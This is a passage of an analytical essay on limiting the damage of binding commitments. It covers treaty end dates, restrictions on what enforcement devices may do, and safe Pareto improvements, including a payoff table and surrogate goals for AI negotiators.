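The simplest protection against a permanent mistake is an end date. Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one state is much stronger when the deal expires, it can demand much better terms. Both states may race to be the stronger one because they expect this. Returning deposits at the end of a treaty can discourage cheating in its last year, but it doesn't remove that reason to race.

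Another option is to restrict what devices may enforce. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends specifying the areas and kinds of commitment for which AI may be used, and cites existing efforts to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Leskelä hopes that a jointly built arbitrator could refuse to verify extortion. The inspectors of self-damaging devices could likewise certify only triggers that respond to the owner's conduct. They would also have to reject triggers that fire when the owner makes a concession, because otherwise the seabed device would pass inspection.

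Forethought also discusses limiting how much of their future wealth individuals can commit, for example to 10%. A similar limit for states would reduce the damage from a bad deal, but a stake that small might not deter a state that would gain a lot by breaking the deal. The parties could instead let a future AI model cancel a deal that was unwise given what they could have known when they made it. The model would have to distinguish mistakes from regret, and a state that was about to break its promise would have a strong incentive to claim it had made a mistake.

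### Making carried-out threats less harmful

If some threats will be made regardless, rivals can agree beforehand to soften what happens when one fails. The seaway scheme, in which two countries first wrote down their choices in private, was one example. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its example, each of two players can dare or swerve. The second can also concede completely, which it would never normally do, giving the first player 8 and itself 0. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then carry out a prearranged result.

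| What they choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player dares and the second swerves, the second concedes and receives 3 of the 8. If both dare, they draw lots, which gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash and otherwise a peaceful outcome. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and have no obvious reason to choose differently.

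In some games, such an agreement works only if a player can also destroy part of its own gain. Otherwise, a change that helps one player would also help the other and alter the choice they face. A self-damaging device could carry out that destruction as part of the agreement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another version, in which two AIs' programs demand 50% and 80% of what they are negotiating over. If the talks fail, one program would normally set off a doomsday device. The AIs could keep the same demands but agree to fight without doomsday devices if the talks fail. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), players will prefer programs that can renegotiate like this as long as others don't punish them for being willing to.

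A third approach is to give an AI negotiator a surrogate goal. The negotiator would care about some harmless loss, such as the destruction of an empty building, as much as about the harm that an opponent would otherwise threaten. The opponent could then threaten the building and get the same response, but carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. Sauerberg and Oesterheld doubt that people could convince others that they had changed their own values in this way, since nobody can inspect their minds closely enough.

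All these schemes could encourage harsher demands by making failure less damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to agree to soften a conflict only if they believe that doing so won't lead to harsher demands, and it has not yet settled how they could establish that. It also warns that hasty commitments could rule out such schemes before anyone considers them. Two states that wanted a milder fallback would have to write it into their devices before sealing them, while they could still agree on the change.
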